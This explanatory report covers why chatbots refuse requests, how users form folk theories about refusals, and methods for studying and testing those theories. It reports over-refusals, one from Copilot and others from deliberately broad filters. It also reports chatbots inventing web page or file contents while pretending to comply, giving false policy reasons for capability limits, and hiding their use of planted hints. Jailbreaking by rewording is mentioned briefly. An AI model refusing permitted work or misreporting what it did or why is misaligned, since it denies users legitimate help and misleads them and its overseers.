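# How users' folk theories of chatbot refusals affect trust, jailbreaking and oversight

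## How chatbot refusals arise and what a folk theory is

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot answer most requests and decline some. A refusal is a response that openly declines all or part of a request. Refusals are the most visible effect of a chatbot's guardrails, a loose term for any training, instruction or filter meant to keep the chatbot from producing certain outputs. Guardrails can also lead to evasion, where the response avoids the request without saying that it is declining, or partial compliance, where the user gets general information instead of the specific answer, often with no sign that anything is missing. Users seldom learn which guardrail caused a response, so they come up with their own explanations, which researchers call folk theories.

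In *Silenced by Design*, El Touny (2026) describes making a harmless request to Microsoft's Copilot for a summary of a magazine article and a think-tank report, both public, on the use of AI in the war in Gaza. Copilot declined, citing "blocked content", and declined again when El Touny retried before publishing. ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok summarised the same material without any warning.

Several quite different events inside the system could have produced that message:

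- Training may have left the model with a tendency to decline requests about armed conflict.
- Microsoft may have written a hidden instruction that rules the topic out.
- A separate filter may have reacted to violent passages in the article.
- A router, the component that decides which model answers a message, may have passed the request to a more cautious model.
- Copilot may have lacked a tool for opening the page, or the knowledge to do without it.
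- The account may have reached a limit, or its plan may not have covered the task.

Whatever the cause, this was an over-refusal: the system refused a harmless request, or one that it could have answered correctly.

### Where a refusal can start

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing. Its developer then trains it on requests paired with good responses, and after that on people's judgements about which of two responses is better. The developer usually fits a second model, called a reward model, to those judgements and uses its scores to adjust the chatbot. Some of the training examples are refusals. Von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues (2024) argue in *Cannot or Should Not?* that these examples greatly affect safety and how often a model invents facts, yet companies keep most of the datasets private.

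This kind of training gives the model a tendency to refuse, spread across its numerical settings, rather than a list of banned topics that anyone could look up. The model can also refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The wording of the training examples affects how often this happens, which users could not guess from the outside. In *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), models answered more of these harmless requests when their safety examples gave only reasons for declining, without an explicit statement of refusal.

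Developers publish the principles behind the training. OpenAI (2025) wants its models to follow developers' and users' instructions except in specific categories that call for refusal or a safer answer. *Claude's constitution* sets out the values that Anthropic trains into Claude and warns that the model's behaviour might not always match them. Earlier messages can also affect whether a chatbot refuses. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to refuse a request that looks ordinary on its own if the surrounding conversation suggests distress or harmful intent.

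The second cause is an instruction from the operator, the company that offers the chatbot to the public. The operator can write a system prompt, which the model receives before the user's first message and the user normally never sees. OpenAI describes a "chain of command" in which its models take instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. A shop's chatbot might therefore decline to discuss politics even though the same model discusses politics elsewhere. Such an instruction can also change what the refusal looks like. In a system prompt for Claude, Anthropic directs the model to respond to questions about message limits and prices by telling users that it doesn't know and sending them to a website. The answer is not false, because the prompt explains that the model lacks current product details, but the user has no reason to suspect an instruction. Anthropic publishes these prompts,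 while other laboratories keep theirs private, as the legal-affairs site Lawfare points out.

A filter, by contrast, works outside the model. Anthropic's filters, which it calls classifiers, are smaller AI systems that check requests and responses and stop exchanges that look dangerous. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that the company deliberately set the classifiers on its Claude Fable 5 model to trigger on some requests it knew were probably harmless, so that they would miss fewer dangerous ones. It adds that users experience this safety margin as the model refusing. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the model launched with almost all biology queries blocked. In August 2026 the company retrained the filter, which cut biology-related interventions by about 85% in its own tests. The same question about a lab result could therefore be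 blocked in July and answered in late August.

These filters also check more than the latest message. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* lists files, web search results, stored memory and content from connected services among the material they check, so text the user never typed can trigger them. If Copilot has a filter like this, the article itself could have triggered it, even if El Touny's request was innocent.

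Routers often work with filters. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that when a classifier flags a message to Fable 5, the system by default sends it to a less capable Claude model, posts a notice and labels the answer with the name of the model that wrote it. The replacement has its own safeguards and may also refuse. The conversation stays on the replacement until the user switches back, so the quality of later, unrelated answers may change. Switching back can trigger the filter again if the flagged message is still in the conversation. Other routers make shorter-lived switches, such as the one OpenAI tested in 2025, which changed ChatGPT's model message by message, according to a company statement reproduced by Willison (2025).

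The remaining causes have nothing to do with danger. A chatbot without an image generator cannot draw, and one without a search tool cannot report an election that took place after its training data ended. Account limits also matter. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on your plan*, Max and Ultra plans include the Fable models as standard, while Pro subscribers pay for them with usage credits. Two colleagues can therefore send the same question and get different results because of what each pays.

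### "Should not" and "cannot"

The causes above are parts of the system that produces a refusal. A refusal also has a reason, and reasons are usually sorted by whether the chatbot should not answer or cannot answer. Von Recum and colleagues used this division to build a taxonomy of 16 categories, which El Touny condenses as follows.

| Group | Category | Reason for declining |
|---|---|---|
| Should not | Chain of command | The developer's system prompt prohibits the task |
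| | Legal compliance | The task would break a law, including copyright law |
| | Information hazards | The information could cause harm |
| | Privacy | The answer would expose someone's personal details, even if lawfully |
| | Not safe for work | The output would be explicit, violent, racist or otherwise offensive |
| Cannot | Modalities | The system lacks the channel it needs, such as image output |
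| | Skills | The model lacks the ability, for instance for a very hard calculation |
| | Invalid premise | The request is contradictory or malformed |
| | Missing information | The facts are too recent, unknown to anyone or absent from the training data, or the user left something out |

The division matters to users because the remedies differ. A user who forgot to attach a file can attach it and try again, but one whose request breaks a rule may need a different service or a review by the provider.

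But the categories overlap. Von Recum and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a graphic image from a model that cannot make images, a request the model both should not and cannot fulfil. A category also does not identify which part of the system caused the refusal, since training, a system prompt and a filter can all enforce the same rule, such as one on dangerous information. El Touny filed Copilot's refusal under three "should not" categories: chain of command, information hazards and not safe for work. Each is plausible, and nothing on the screen showed which applied. Research is also thinnest on the causes users can see least. Von Recum and colleagues left refusals caused by system prompts out of their labelled data, partly because most public training datasets contain no system prompts.

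Refusals based on missing knowledge and refusals based on safety rules sound alike, and some evidence suggests that they also begin alike inside the model. For *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) wrote 213 sets of closely matched requests. One template asked for the phone number of either an invented person, which the model could not know, or a real private individual, which it should not give. The researchers compared the internal activity of six small open models when they refused a request and when they answered a near-identical one. The shift towards refusing pointed in a similar direction for both kinds of refusal, with a similarity between 0.70 and 0.79 on a scale where 1 means identical. Signals specific to missing knowledge or to safety rules emerged mainly in later layers. Son and colleagues conclude that the refusal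 is settled first and the reason for it is specified afterwards. It is less certain that much larger commercial models work this way.

The reasons stated in refusals are not much help either, because the most common one, ethics, is also one of the least informative. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 200 harmful prompts to 16 models and classified the reasons in the refusals. Most models mainly cited ethics, rather than the provider's rules or a lack of ability. In a further 2% of cases, a safety filter blocked the request and the researchers received only an error. Von Recum and colleagues considered a category for ethical considerations but dropped it because such appeals appeared alongside so many of the other reasons.

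### Why the same request can fail once and then succeed

A chatbot writes its response in small pieces, each a word or part of a word. At every step, the model scores each possible next piece, and the software turns the scores into probabilities and uses them to pick a piece at random. A piece with score *z* gets a probability proportional to e^(*z*/*T*), where *T* is a setting called temperature. When the temperature is near zero, the software almost always picks the top-scoring piece. At higher temperatures, it picks lower-scoring pieces more often. Each chosen piece becomes part of the text the model uses to score the next one, so an opening of "Sorry" or "Sure" can determine the rest of the response.

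*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) measured the effect on four small open models. Each model received 876 harmful prompts under 20 combinations of temperature and random starting point, and another model labelled every response as refusal, partial answer or compliance. Depending on the model, the label changed at least once for 18% to 28% of the prompts. Even at temperature zero, it changed for 5% to 12% of them, which Larsen attributes to tiny differences in how the hardware does arithmetic and to errors by the labelling model. Labels changed most for requests for copyrighted text and hardly at all for requests about self-harm, so chance seems to matter mainly where the boundary for refusal is unclear. Results may differ for harmless requests on commercial chatbots, though an over-refused request is quite likely to be near such a boundary.

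Chance of this kind can easily mislead people. If a chatbot refuses a certain request 30% of the time, a user who is refused, rewords the request and tries again in a new conversation has a 70% chance of getting an answer even if the new wording makes no difference. A user who gets an answer will probably credit the wording. One person told El Touny that ChatGPT had refused a question about the US government's AI Action Plan on safety grounds, then answered a rephrased version. The phrasing may have mattered, but finding out would take several attempts with each wording. Copilot's second refusal of the Gaza material is mild evidence that chance was not the explanation in that case.

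### What a chatbot's own explanation is worth

El Touny took the obvious step after a refusal and asked the chatbot why. It gave a vague answer, then a more detailed one after further prompting. There are good reasons to give both answers little weight.

The way a chatbot system is built can limit how accurately it explains a refusal. If a separate filter stopped the request, the model that writes the explanation has no record of the filter's decision unless the system is designed to supply one. If a system prompt caused the refusal, the same prompt may also determine what the model tells the user about it. If the refusal came from the model's own training, an accurate explanation depends on whether the model can report on its own workings.

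A model can partly predict its own refusals. Gondil (2026), in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, asked four models whether they would refuse each of 300 requests and their paraphrases, then sent the same requests in fresh conversations. Overall, the models' predictions were right 80% to 96% of the time. For requests that a model refused only some of the time, accuracy fell to between 56% and 79%, close to chance at the lower end. High stated confidence did not always mean higher accuracy. At the highest confidence rating, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 98% of the time, against 96% overall, while Llama 3.1 405B was right 76% of the time, against 80% overall.

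However, good predictions need not come from self-knowledge. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) compared models' descriptions of their own behaviour with measurements of it across nine tests, including tests of bias, lying under pressure and giving in to a user's pushback. The correlation was 0.04, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. It rose to 0.24 when the models saw the exact test questions, but the same models' answers about "capable AI agents in general" predicted their behaviour just as well, at 0.28. The self-descriptions were also skewed in the models' favour. This evidence suggests that when a model explains itself, it relies mostly on a general picture of how AI assistants behave.

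Some evidence points the other way. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) discusses an experiment in which researchers trained two models to make choices according to random preferences, such as which features matter in a flat. The models' later reports of those preferences correlated with their choices at about 0.5, well above chance. However, the models may have learned a description of the preferences as a fact during training, and reporting a stable preference does not show that a model can identify what caused a particular response. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence as mixed and any ability to introspect as "narrow, unreliable, and dependent on the experimental setup". It also covers work in which models used hints that researchers had planted in a question, but acknowledged them in their written reasoning only a minority of the time.

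None of these experiments asked a model to explain a refusal it had just given, so the evidence against trusting such explanations is indirect. But it is strong enough that nobody should treat one as a diagnosis. A notice from the software that blocked or rerouted the message, such as the label Anthropic shows when it switches models, is much better evidence, although it may not identify the passage that triggered the block or switch.

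### Folk theories

A folk theory is a non-expert's informal explanation of how a system works, which they use to decide how to act. The closely related term "mental model" comes from psychology and means a person's internal picture of a system, which lets them predict what it will do next. Some researchers use the two terms interchangeably. Roughly, though, a mental model can be vague and unspoken, while a folk theory is a claim about causes that its holder could explain to others.

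The idea of folk theories reached computing partly through research on home computer security. In *Folk Models of Home Computer Security* (2010), Rick Wash interviewed home computer users and identified eight folk models, four about viruses and four about hackers. Some people thought hackers were criminals who pursue only rich or important targets, so they saw little point in protecting an ordinary home computer and neglected expert advice. Researchers collect false theories like this one because they explain people's behaviour.

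Motahhare Eslami and colleagues applied the idea to social media. In a 2015 study they found that more than half of 40 Facebook users did not know that an algorithm chose the posts in their feed. Some had thought posts were missing because their friends had decided to hide them. A second study, in 2016, catalogued ten folk theories of how feeds select posts. Unlike a feed, a chatbot gives a fluent explanation of itself on request, and the user may build a theory on that explanation.

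Users act differently depending on their theory of why chatbots refuse. Someone who believes that a filter reacts to single words may change the words and try again. That can amount to jailbreaking, which means trying to obtain an output that the chatbot has refused or that its provider wants it to refuse. Someone who believes that a chatbot always declines when it is unsure may treat every answer as reliable. This is misplaced trust, which means relying on a chatbot more than its reliability or protections justify. Users who believe that the provider is censoring a subject may disengage by using the chatbot less, abandoning it or moving to another service. Beliefs also affect oversight, in which users, the provider, outside auditors or regulators check and correct what a chatbot does. Anthropic asks users to report wrongly blocked requests so that it can narrow its filters, but a user who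 thinks the block is deliberate policy has little reason to report it.

Research on refusals often measures users' reactions rather than their folk theories. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which Eslami co-wrote, 480 people rated chatbot responses for frustration, satisfaction, willingness to use the chatbot again and similar reactions. Such ratings show how a refusal feels but not what the person thinks caused it. Two users may be equally annoyed by the same message, but if one blames censorship and the other a badly worded question, they will probably do different things next.

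## Finding out what users believe about refusals

In published work, researchers have hardly ever asked users directly why they think a chatbot refused. Most studies of refusals collect ratings, and most studies of folk theories cover users' beliefs about how chatbots work in general. Anyone who wants to know what users believe about refusals has to infer it from research done for other purposes or ask users themselves.

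Opinions about what a chatbot ought to do, like ratings, can be mistaken for folk theories. At the end of their study, Zheng and colleagues asked people which kinds of request chatbots should refuse, such as those involving offensive language, dangerous topics, private information or falsehoods. Someone can believe that a chatbot should never give out home addresses and still have no idea why it refused to summarise an article. These opinions also shift with experience. The way the chatbot responded accounted for about 22% of the variation in people's ethical judgements, while the purpose behind the request accounted for almost none. Researchers should therefore ask users to explain a refusal before asking whether it was right.

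### Asking people

Focus groups are a good way to hear theories in people's own words, because participants have to explain themselves to each other. *Into the black box* (Li, Kim and Lou, 2026) used them to study how laypeople make sense of chatbots such as ChatGPT. Participants had theories about where a chatbot gets its knowledge and how it works, what it is like, and what users expect from it. They built these theories by interpreting terms such as "machine learning", drawing conclusions from their own use of chatbots, and comparing chatbots to familiar objects. The theories shaped their strategies for using chatbots.

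Li, Kim and Lou studied people's theories of how chatbots work, but people seem to form theories of refusals in much the same ways. Some evidence comes from *Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a study of refusals in conversations about mental health. One man interviewed felt betrayed by a refusal even though he knew it was "just the machine with safety protocols", the kind of technical phrase people pick up and interpret. A woman had learned from long use to recognise the stock phrases that mark an evasion. Another man reasoned by comparison: "If Google can know a lot, then AI should know everything". Someone who makes that comparison may look for a motive behind a refusal without considering that the chatbot may lack the knowledge.

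The requests that chatbots refuse are often about sex, drugs, health or politics, and people in a group may not want to discuss them in front of strangers. A confident speaker can also give the rest of the group a theory they did not have when they arrived.

One-to-one interviews avoid both problems but reach fewer people. Tang and colleagues first surveyed 53 people in the United States, of whom 32 used chatbots for mental health support and 21 were mental health professionals. Only 13 of the users had met a refusal while seeking support. The researchers then interviewed six users and ten professionals. They asked the users to talk through their conversations, the moment of refusal, how it felt and what they wished had happened. These questions did not cover the cause of the refusal, so users' explanations came up only in passing.

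This is the closest any of these studies comes to asking users why a chatbot refused, but its evidence about users' own theories comes from six volunteers. One of the professionals expected a depressed person to take a refusal to mean that "even the AI doesn't want to help me". This is an informed prediction that researchers could test, but no user in the study reported believing it.

Interviewers also have to separate a user's theory from the wording of the refusal. Ethics is the most common reason stated in refusals, but 23% of the refusals that Li, Wang and colleagues collected included no reason, as did 92% of those from GPT-4o. A user who says "it thought my question was unethical" may only be repeating what the chatbot wrote. The same sentence is much better evidence of what the user believes if the refusal included no reason.

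Surveys can reach far more people than interviews and can produce national estimates. Mishra (2026), in *How do people think AI works?*, reanalysed a survey of 2,301 American adults, weighted to represent the country, that the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research ran in August 2025. When asked what chatbots do, 86% correctly chose the answer that they write and answer questions with text. But a multiple-choice question includes only the explanations its author thought of, and respondents can tick a box even if they have never thought about the matter. The 42% of respondents who had never used a chatbot would have to guess why chatbots refuse or repeat something they had heard, so researchers surveying people about refusals should first ask whether they have experienced one.

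Even that filter would miss users who got an evasion or partial compliance and didn't notice that the chatbot had held anything back, because they would say it had never refused them. The woman who had learned to spot evasions called them "camouflage" and told Tang and colleagues that open refusals were easier to identify. It is safer to ask people whether a chatbot has ever failed to give them what they asked for, and then ask what happened.

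### Reading public posts

People often explain refusals without being asked, in posts on sites such as Reddit. Researchers can collect these posts in large numbers, and they haven't suggested a theory to the writers. But the posts are hard to find, because people with different theories use different words.

Tang and colleagues looked for real cases to use in their survey by searching five mental health forums on Reddit, as well as news coverage. They combined the names of 15 companies, models and chatbots with terms such as "refuse", "deny" and "guardrails". They noticed that people who recognised a refusal as a safety measure often wrote about "guardrails", while people who did not often wrote that the chatbot had "stopped working", so they added that phrase to the search. A researcher who searched only for "guardrails" would have missed most of the people who did not understand refusals,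 and would have concluded that users understand them quite well.

The search was also inefficient, with only 18 relevant results out of 2,791: 11 news articles and seven posts. Many of the other Reddit posts were about therapists, doctors or crisis services turning people away. The relevant cases were mostly negative, as the researchers expected, since people have little reason to post about a refusal they found sensible.

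Larger studies have an AI model read all the text instead of searching it for keywords. For *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026) collected 668,063 posts from 20 Reddit forums about AI, dating from October 2022 to December 2025. They used a language model to identify themes in the posts that mentioned a particular company or model, which produced 236 themes after duplicates were merged. They also used it to label each post with the themes it expressed. They then compared how common each theme was before and after a new model's release, using 46 days on either side for OpenAI's models.

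After GPT-5 was released in August 2025, the share of negative posts rose by 10.3 percentage points. The theme that grew most was perceived decline (a drop in quality, speed or reliability), which rose by 9.3 points. It was followed by disappointment after the hype (8.8 points), unexpected downgrades or version changes (7.4), the removal of features (6.8) and inconsistent behaviour (5.9).

Complaints about censorship were not among the five themes that rose most after GPT-5 or the five that fell most. They therefore probably rose by no more than 5.9 points, the smallest of those five rises, or fell by no more than 3.3, the smallest of the five falls.

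The figures for the next release, GPT-5.1, are harder to interpret. A theme called "Perceived Limitations & Censorship" fell by 10.6 points, while frustration with moderation, refusals and restrictions rose by 3.5 points. Either figure alone could mislead readers about whether users had become more or less worried about censorship.

The fall probably doesn't reflect a real drop in complaints about censorship. The theme also covers reduced capabilities, and it shrank implausibly fast. Rahimzadeh and colleagues switched to a different statistical test whenever one of the counts they were comparing was below five. They used that test here, so the theme went from more than 500 posts before the release to fewer than five afterwards, out of roughly 5,000 in each period. Users are unlikely to have stopped discussing the subject that completely while complaining more about moderation.

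A likelier cause is the way the researchers scored the posts. To save computing time, they divided the posts into 365 batches, had the model draw up themes for each batch, and scored each post only against the themes from its own batch. Similar complaints made after the release may have landed in batches where the theme had another name. The same problem could have inflated the rise in perceived decline after GPT-5. However, sentiment, which the researchers measured without using these themes, also worsened sharply, so the backlash itself was real.

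More fundamentally, these themes measure complaints rather than explanations. A person who writes that ChatGPT has got worse may have noticed more refusals, or only slower answers, and may blame a new model, a cost-cutting company or nothing in particular. One user, whose post Rahimzadeh and colleagues paraphrase to protect the user's identity, had the folk theory that new safety updates were blocking conversations the user had been having for months. To count such theories, someone would have to code the posts by the cause each writer gives.

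Reddit also leaves out many users. The people who post in forums about AI tend to be technically engaged early adopters, and in this collection negative posts outnumbered positive ones by nearly two to one. The study did not cover image-only posts, such as a screenshot of a refusal, and AI may have written some of the posts it did cover.

### Reading chat logs

Conversation logs record what people did when a chatbot refused, rather than what they remember or choose to share. But logs are the easiest evidence to overinterpret, because people rarely tell a chatbot what they believe about it.

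*User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues, 2026) uses WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in exchange for sharing their chats. The chatbot could only read and write text. It could not access the web, run programs, make images or remember earlier conversations. Any request that assumed one of these abilities was therefore a sign that the user might misunderstand what the chatbot could do.

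The researchers took 11,429 English conversations that contained Python code. AI models picked out the likely cases, and the researchers checked 754 conversations by hand. They found at least one such request in 450 of them.

| What the request took for granted | Conversations | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the internet | 221 | Asking the chatbot to look at a website |
| Reliable calculation | 85 | Asking for the value of an integral |
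| Running code | 84 | Asking it to run a program and see if it works |
| Output other than text | 62 | Asking for a picture of a graph |
| Memory of earlier conversations | 8 | Asking for a reminder of an earlier instruction |
| Access to the user's computer | 7 | Asking it to copy code to the clipboard |
| Up-to-date knowledge | 6 | Asking for code that works with the latest version of a tool |
| A command that clears the conversation | 5 | Typing "clear" |

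Some conversations appear in more than one row. The counts are minimums because the AI models will have missed some cases, and they do not show how common each mistake is among users in general.

In just 30.7% of the 450 conversations, the chatbot openly said it could not do something. Otherwise it might add a caveat, do a different task or pretend to comply, for example by describing a web page it had never seen. Open refusals were most common for images and other non-text output, at 62.9%, and much rarer for internet access, at 25.3%. A text-only chatbot can invent the contents of a web page much more easily than it can fake a picture.

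This difference may affect how long a mistaken belief lasts. The logs contained no names, so O'Brien and colleagues used scrambled internet addresses as a rough stand-in for individual users. Of the addresses with a request for internet access, 18% had another such request in a different conversation. None of the 62 addresses with a request for images or other non-text output had a repeat request. A clear refusal may have corrected the belief, or it may have led people to give up on the chatbot and leave. The researchers could not tell which, since the log would look the same either way. Any study of refusals that relies on logs has this problem, because the users who were most put off are the most likely to be missing.

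The researchers call what they found potential misconceptions, because a request doesn't always show what the user believes. Someone who asks a text-only chatbot for a picture may believe it can draw, or may just be testing it. A student may have pasted in a whole homework assignment without thinking about which parts a chatbot could do. In an earlier attempt, the team also labelled vaguer requests, such as asking whether a program "works", which might mean that the user expects the chatbot to run it. The labellers agreed only moderately, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement rose to 0.72 after they restricted themselves to the eight clearer kinds and tightened the definitions. Since trained researchers with the full transcript had trouble agreeing on what a user expected, a company's automatic analysis of its own logs deserves some suspicion.

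Users reveal what they believe about refusals when they argue with the chatbot. After it declined to decode some text, one user replied, "You are able to give the output just give it", evidently thinking that the chatbot could do the task but wouldn't. Another repeatedly asked to see a log file that did not exist. The chatbot first explained that the file name was only a placeholder from its own example, and then made up some contents anyway. The recorded conversation ends there, but a user could reasonably learn from such an exchange that repeating a request can overcome a refusal.

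Logs also preserve the exact wording of the refusal, which people may misremember in an interview. In one conversation, the chatbot declined to help collect data from a website, saying this was unethical and against OpenAI's policies. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the actual obstacle was its lack of internet access. If the user came away believing in a strict rule against collecting web data, they got that belief from the chatbot.

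Most of the misconceptions in this study are beliefs about what a chatbot can do, which users hold before a refusal, rather than explanations of why it refused. The people in the logs were also unusual. They wrote in English about Python, many probably worked in IT, and all had agreed to share their conversations, which would deter anyone with something private to ask. Many current chatbots can search the web and run code, so some of these requests would now be sensible.

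### The explanations on record

Together, these sources contain seven recognisable explanations of refusals. Each example shows that at least one person has described a refusal that way, but not how many people would agree. Most of the examples come from the six users Tang and colleagues interviewed.

| Explanation | Example | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| The message set off a trigger | A woman told Tang and colleagues that an open refusal lets you know "something you said is tripping the system" | Whether she pictured a list of banned words or something that judges the whole message |
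| The chatbot is unwilling | A man who saw ChatGPT as a friend was angry when "it didn't want to talk to me any longer" | Whether he meant this literally |
| The chatbot misjudged the user | A man mentioned that alcohol now made him tired, and the chatbot replied that it could not give medical advice | What he thought had caused the mistake |
| The chatbot is being careful | The man who had been angry later decided that it stops him when he is "getting too worked up" | Whether he credited the chatbot or its designers |
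| The company is imposing its interests or values | A woman called open refusals "corporate" and blamed "Western normative frameworks" for the chatbot's unease about her religious practices | Whether she suspected self-protection, prejudice or carelessness |
| The tool is broken | People posted that a chatbot had "stopped working" when it had refused | Whether some of them had met a real fault |
| A separate safety system is interrupting | The same woman said that "the safety model pops up" and that open refusals are "clearly different from the main system" | Whether she thought the main system would otherwise have answered |

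Some Reddit users give political versions of the company explanation. Rahimzadeh and colleagues found that after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, users complained of censorship when it refused to answer questions on politically sensitive subjects or deleted its answers. Some Grok users accused its owner, Elon Musk, of censoring the chatbot.

People can hold several of these explanations at once. The woman in the last row blamed both a separate safety model and the company behind it, which are compatible explanations because the company could have installed the safety model. The man who felt betrayed by "the machine with safety protocols" had an accurate enough theory but still reacted as if a friend had let him down. A survey that allows only one answer would make such people leave out part of what they think.

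Users' explanations also change over time. The man who thought the chatbot no longer wanted to talk to him came to see the refusal as reasonable. Explanations may also become less favorable. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) raises the possibility that people take an occasional refusal as caution but repeated refusals as incompetence, and notes that researchers have paid little attention to how often users meet refusals. What users tell a researcher about a refusal may therefore depend on how many they have already met.

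Some of the phrases in the table may be just figures of speech. People say a printer doesn't want to print without believing it has wishes. The best way to find out what someone believes is to ask what they expect to happen next, because different explanations lead to different predictions. Someone who thinks a banned word triggered the refusal should expect a synonym to work. Someone who thinks the tool is broken should expect the same message to work tomorrow, and someone who blames company policy should expect neither to help.

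### A short interview about a refusal

None of the published studies uses quite the right set of questions, so the interview below draws on their methods and tries to avoid their mistakes. It should take about 20 minutes. The interviewer should avoid the words "refusal", "guardrail", "filter" and "censorship" until the participant uses them, because each suggests an answer.

1. **"Can you show me a time when a chatbot didn't give you what you asked for?"** A real conversation is better than a memory, and this wording also brings in evasions and partial compliance. Participants should be free to hide parts of the conversation or describe it instead.
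2. **"What did it tell you about why?"** The answer puts the chatbot's stated reason on record, so that the interviewer can later tell it apart from the participant's own view.
3. **"Why do you think it responded that way?"** This is the central question. If the answer is a single word such as "safety" or "politics", the interviewer can ask what happened between sending the message and seeing the reply.
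4. **"Could it have been anything else? How sure are you?"** Many people will have more than one explanation, and some will have made one up on the spot to be helpful.
5. **"What gave you that idea?"** It may have come from a technical term, an experiment, a comparison, a friend, a news story or the chatbot itself.
6. **"What would happen if you sent the same message again tomorrow? What if you changed the wording, or used a different chatbot?"** The predictions show whether the participant means the explanation literally, and the interviewer can test some of them afterwards.
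7. **"What did you do next, and why?"** This connects the belief to an action, which might be rewording the request, giving up, complaining or switching to another service.
8. **"Has this happened before, and did you explain it the same way then?"** The answer shows whether the theory has changed with experience.
9. **"How did you feel about it, and do you think it should have answered?"** Reactions and opinions come last so that they do not colour the explanation.

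The interviewer should not correct anyone before the end of the interview. They should try to recruit people who have stopped using a chatbot as well as current users, because former users are missing from recent logs and have less reason to post in forums about a product they have left.

Once interviews stop producing new explanations, a researcher can run a survey to find out how common each one is. The survey can list the explanations in participants' own words and let respondents choose more than one. If respondents also agree to share their chat logs, the researcher can check whether their behavior fits the explanations they chose.

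## Checking users' beliefs against what the system does

Interviews and surveys can establish what users believe about a refusal, but checking whether they are right requires observing the chatbot. A provider can look at its own records, while everyone else has to rely on the chatbot's responses, the labels on the screen and whatever the provider publishes. This evidence is often enough to rule out some explanations.

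### Testing a folk theory

A complaint from September 2026 makes a good practice case. *'Responsible AI at Work'* (2026), The AI Downside's round-up of posts from the technology forum Hacker News, reports that Claude blocked a request involving a poetry book that had been in the public domain in the United States since 1 January. A user might well conclude that Claude was being prudish about the poems. One commenter instead blamed a copyright filter, which apparently still treated the book as protected. A blog quoting a forum is weak evidence for either explanation, but a Claude user could test both in five steps.

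1. Turn the belief into a prediction. "Claude is prudish" is too vague to be wrong. "Claude will refuse to reproduce racy poems but not tame ones" could turn out to be false.
2. Name a rival explanation and work out what it predicts. A copyright filter should block tame poems from this book too, and should let through racy poems that are centuries old.
3. Find an observation that separates the two. Asking for a racy poem from the book is useless, because both explanations predict a refusal. It is better to ask for a tame poem from the book and a racy one from the seventeenth century. A prudish Claude should refuse only the old poem, while a copyright filter should block only the tame one.
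4. Hold the model and the context fixed, so that nothing differs between attempts except the poem.
5. Repeat both requests enough times to rule out luck.

To hold the context fixed, every attempt needs a new conversation with the same wording, account and settings, and with any memory feature switched off. Even then, earlier conversations may affect ChatGPT's responses, because OpenAI has a model write "safety summaries", short notes about earlier conversations that ChatGPT can use in later ones. OpenAI keeps these summaries for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns. They should not affect a question about poetry, but they could spoil a test of how ChatGPT responds to talk of self-harm.

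The model can also change while its name stays the same. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list five changes to GPT-5.2 in ChatGPT between 10 January and 10 February 2026, three to its thinking time and two to its style. If someone tried one poem in January and the other in February, any difference in the responses might have come from an update. Alternating between the two requests on the same day avoids this.

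Developers can often choose a dated version of a model through the API, the interface that lets other software use it. That keeps the model fixed, but the API leaves out parts of the consumer app that may have caused the refusal.

### How many attempts are enough

Suppose Claude refuses the tame poem in three of five attempts and the old racy one in one of five. This result doesn't support the copyright explanation, because chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about half the time if Claude were equally likely to refuse both poems. Fisher's exact test gives this probability, called *p*. Four refusals can fall among ten attempts in 210 ways, and in 110 of those the split between the poems is at least as uneven as three to one, so *p* is 110/210, or about 0.52.

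The same refusal rates mean much more when they come from more attempts.

| Attempts per poem | Refusals of the tame poem | Refusals of the racy poem | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 1 | 0.52 |
| 20 | 12 | 4 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 60 | 20 | 0.00000001 |

With 100 attempts each, luck is not a plausible explanation, and the true gap in refusal rates is probably between 28 and 52 percentage points. With 20 attempts each, luck is still unlikely, but the gap could be anywhere from about 12 to 68 points. The tester should fix the number of attempts in advance, because someone who keeps testing until the result looks convincing has a good chance of getting that result by luck.

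Even 60 refusals against 20 would show only that Claude treats these two poems differently. The tame poem might be longer, or contain a word that some other filter reacts to. Using several poems of each kind would help rule out such differences. A filter that recognised the book should block it nearly every time, so a rate of 60% would hint at something less rigid, such as a tendency the model learned in training.

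### Was ChatGPT switching models?

In September 2025, many ChatGPT users came to believe the system was switching models in the middle of conversations. They were largely right, though OpenAI had disclosed more about the switching than many of them realised.

The existence of a router had been public for weeks. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default on 7 August, according to the chronology in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). OpenAI described GPT-5 in ChatGPT as "a single auto-switching system" in its release notes. By 12 August, Goldman (2025) had reported on the reaction to the router in *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*.

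Then, on 2 September, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced another use for the router. OpenAI would "soon" send some sensitive conversations, such as those where the system detected signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected. Reasoning models spend longer thinking before they answer.

On 27 September, after users had published evidence of switching, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that OpenAI had started testing it. In a statement that Willison reproduced, Turley said that "sensitive and emotional topics" triggered the switch and promised that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked.

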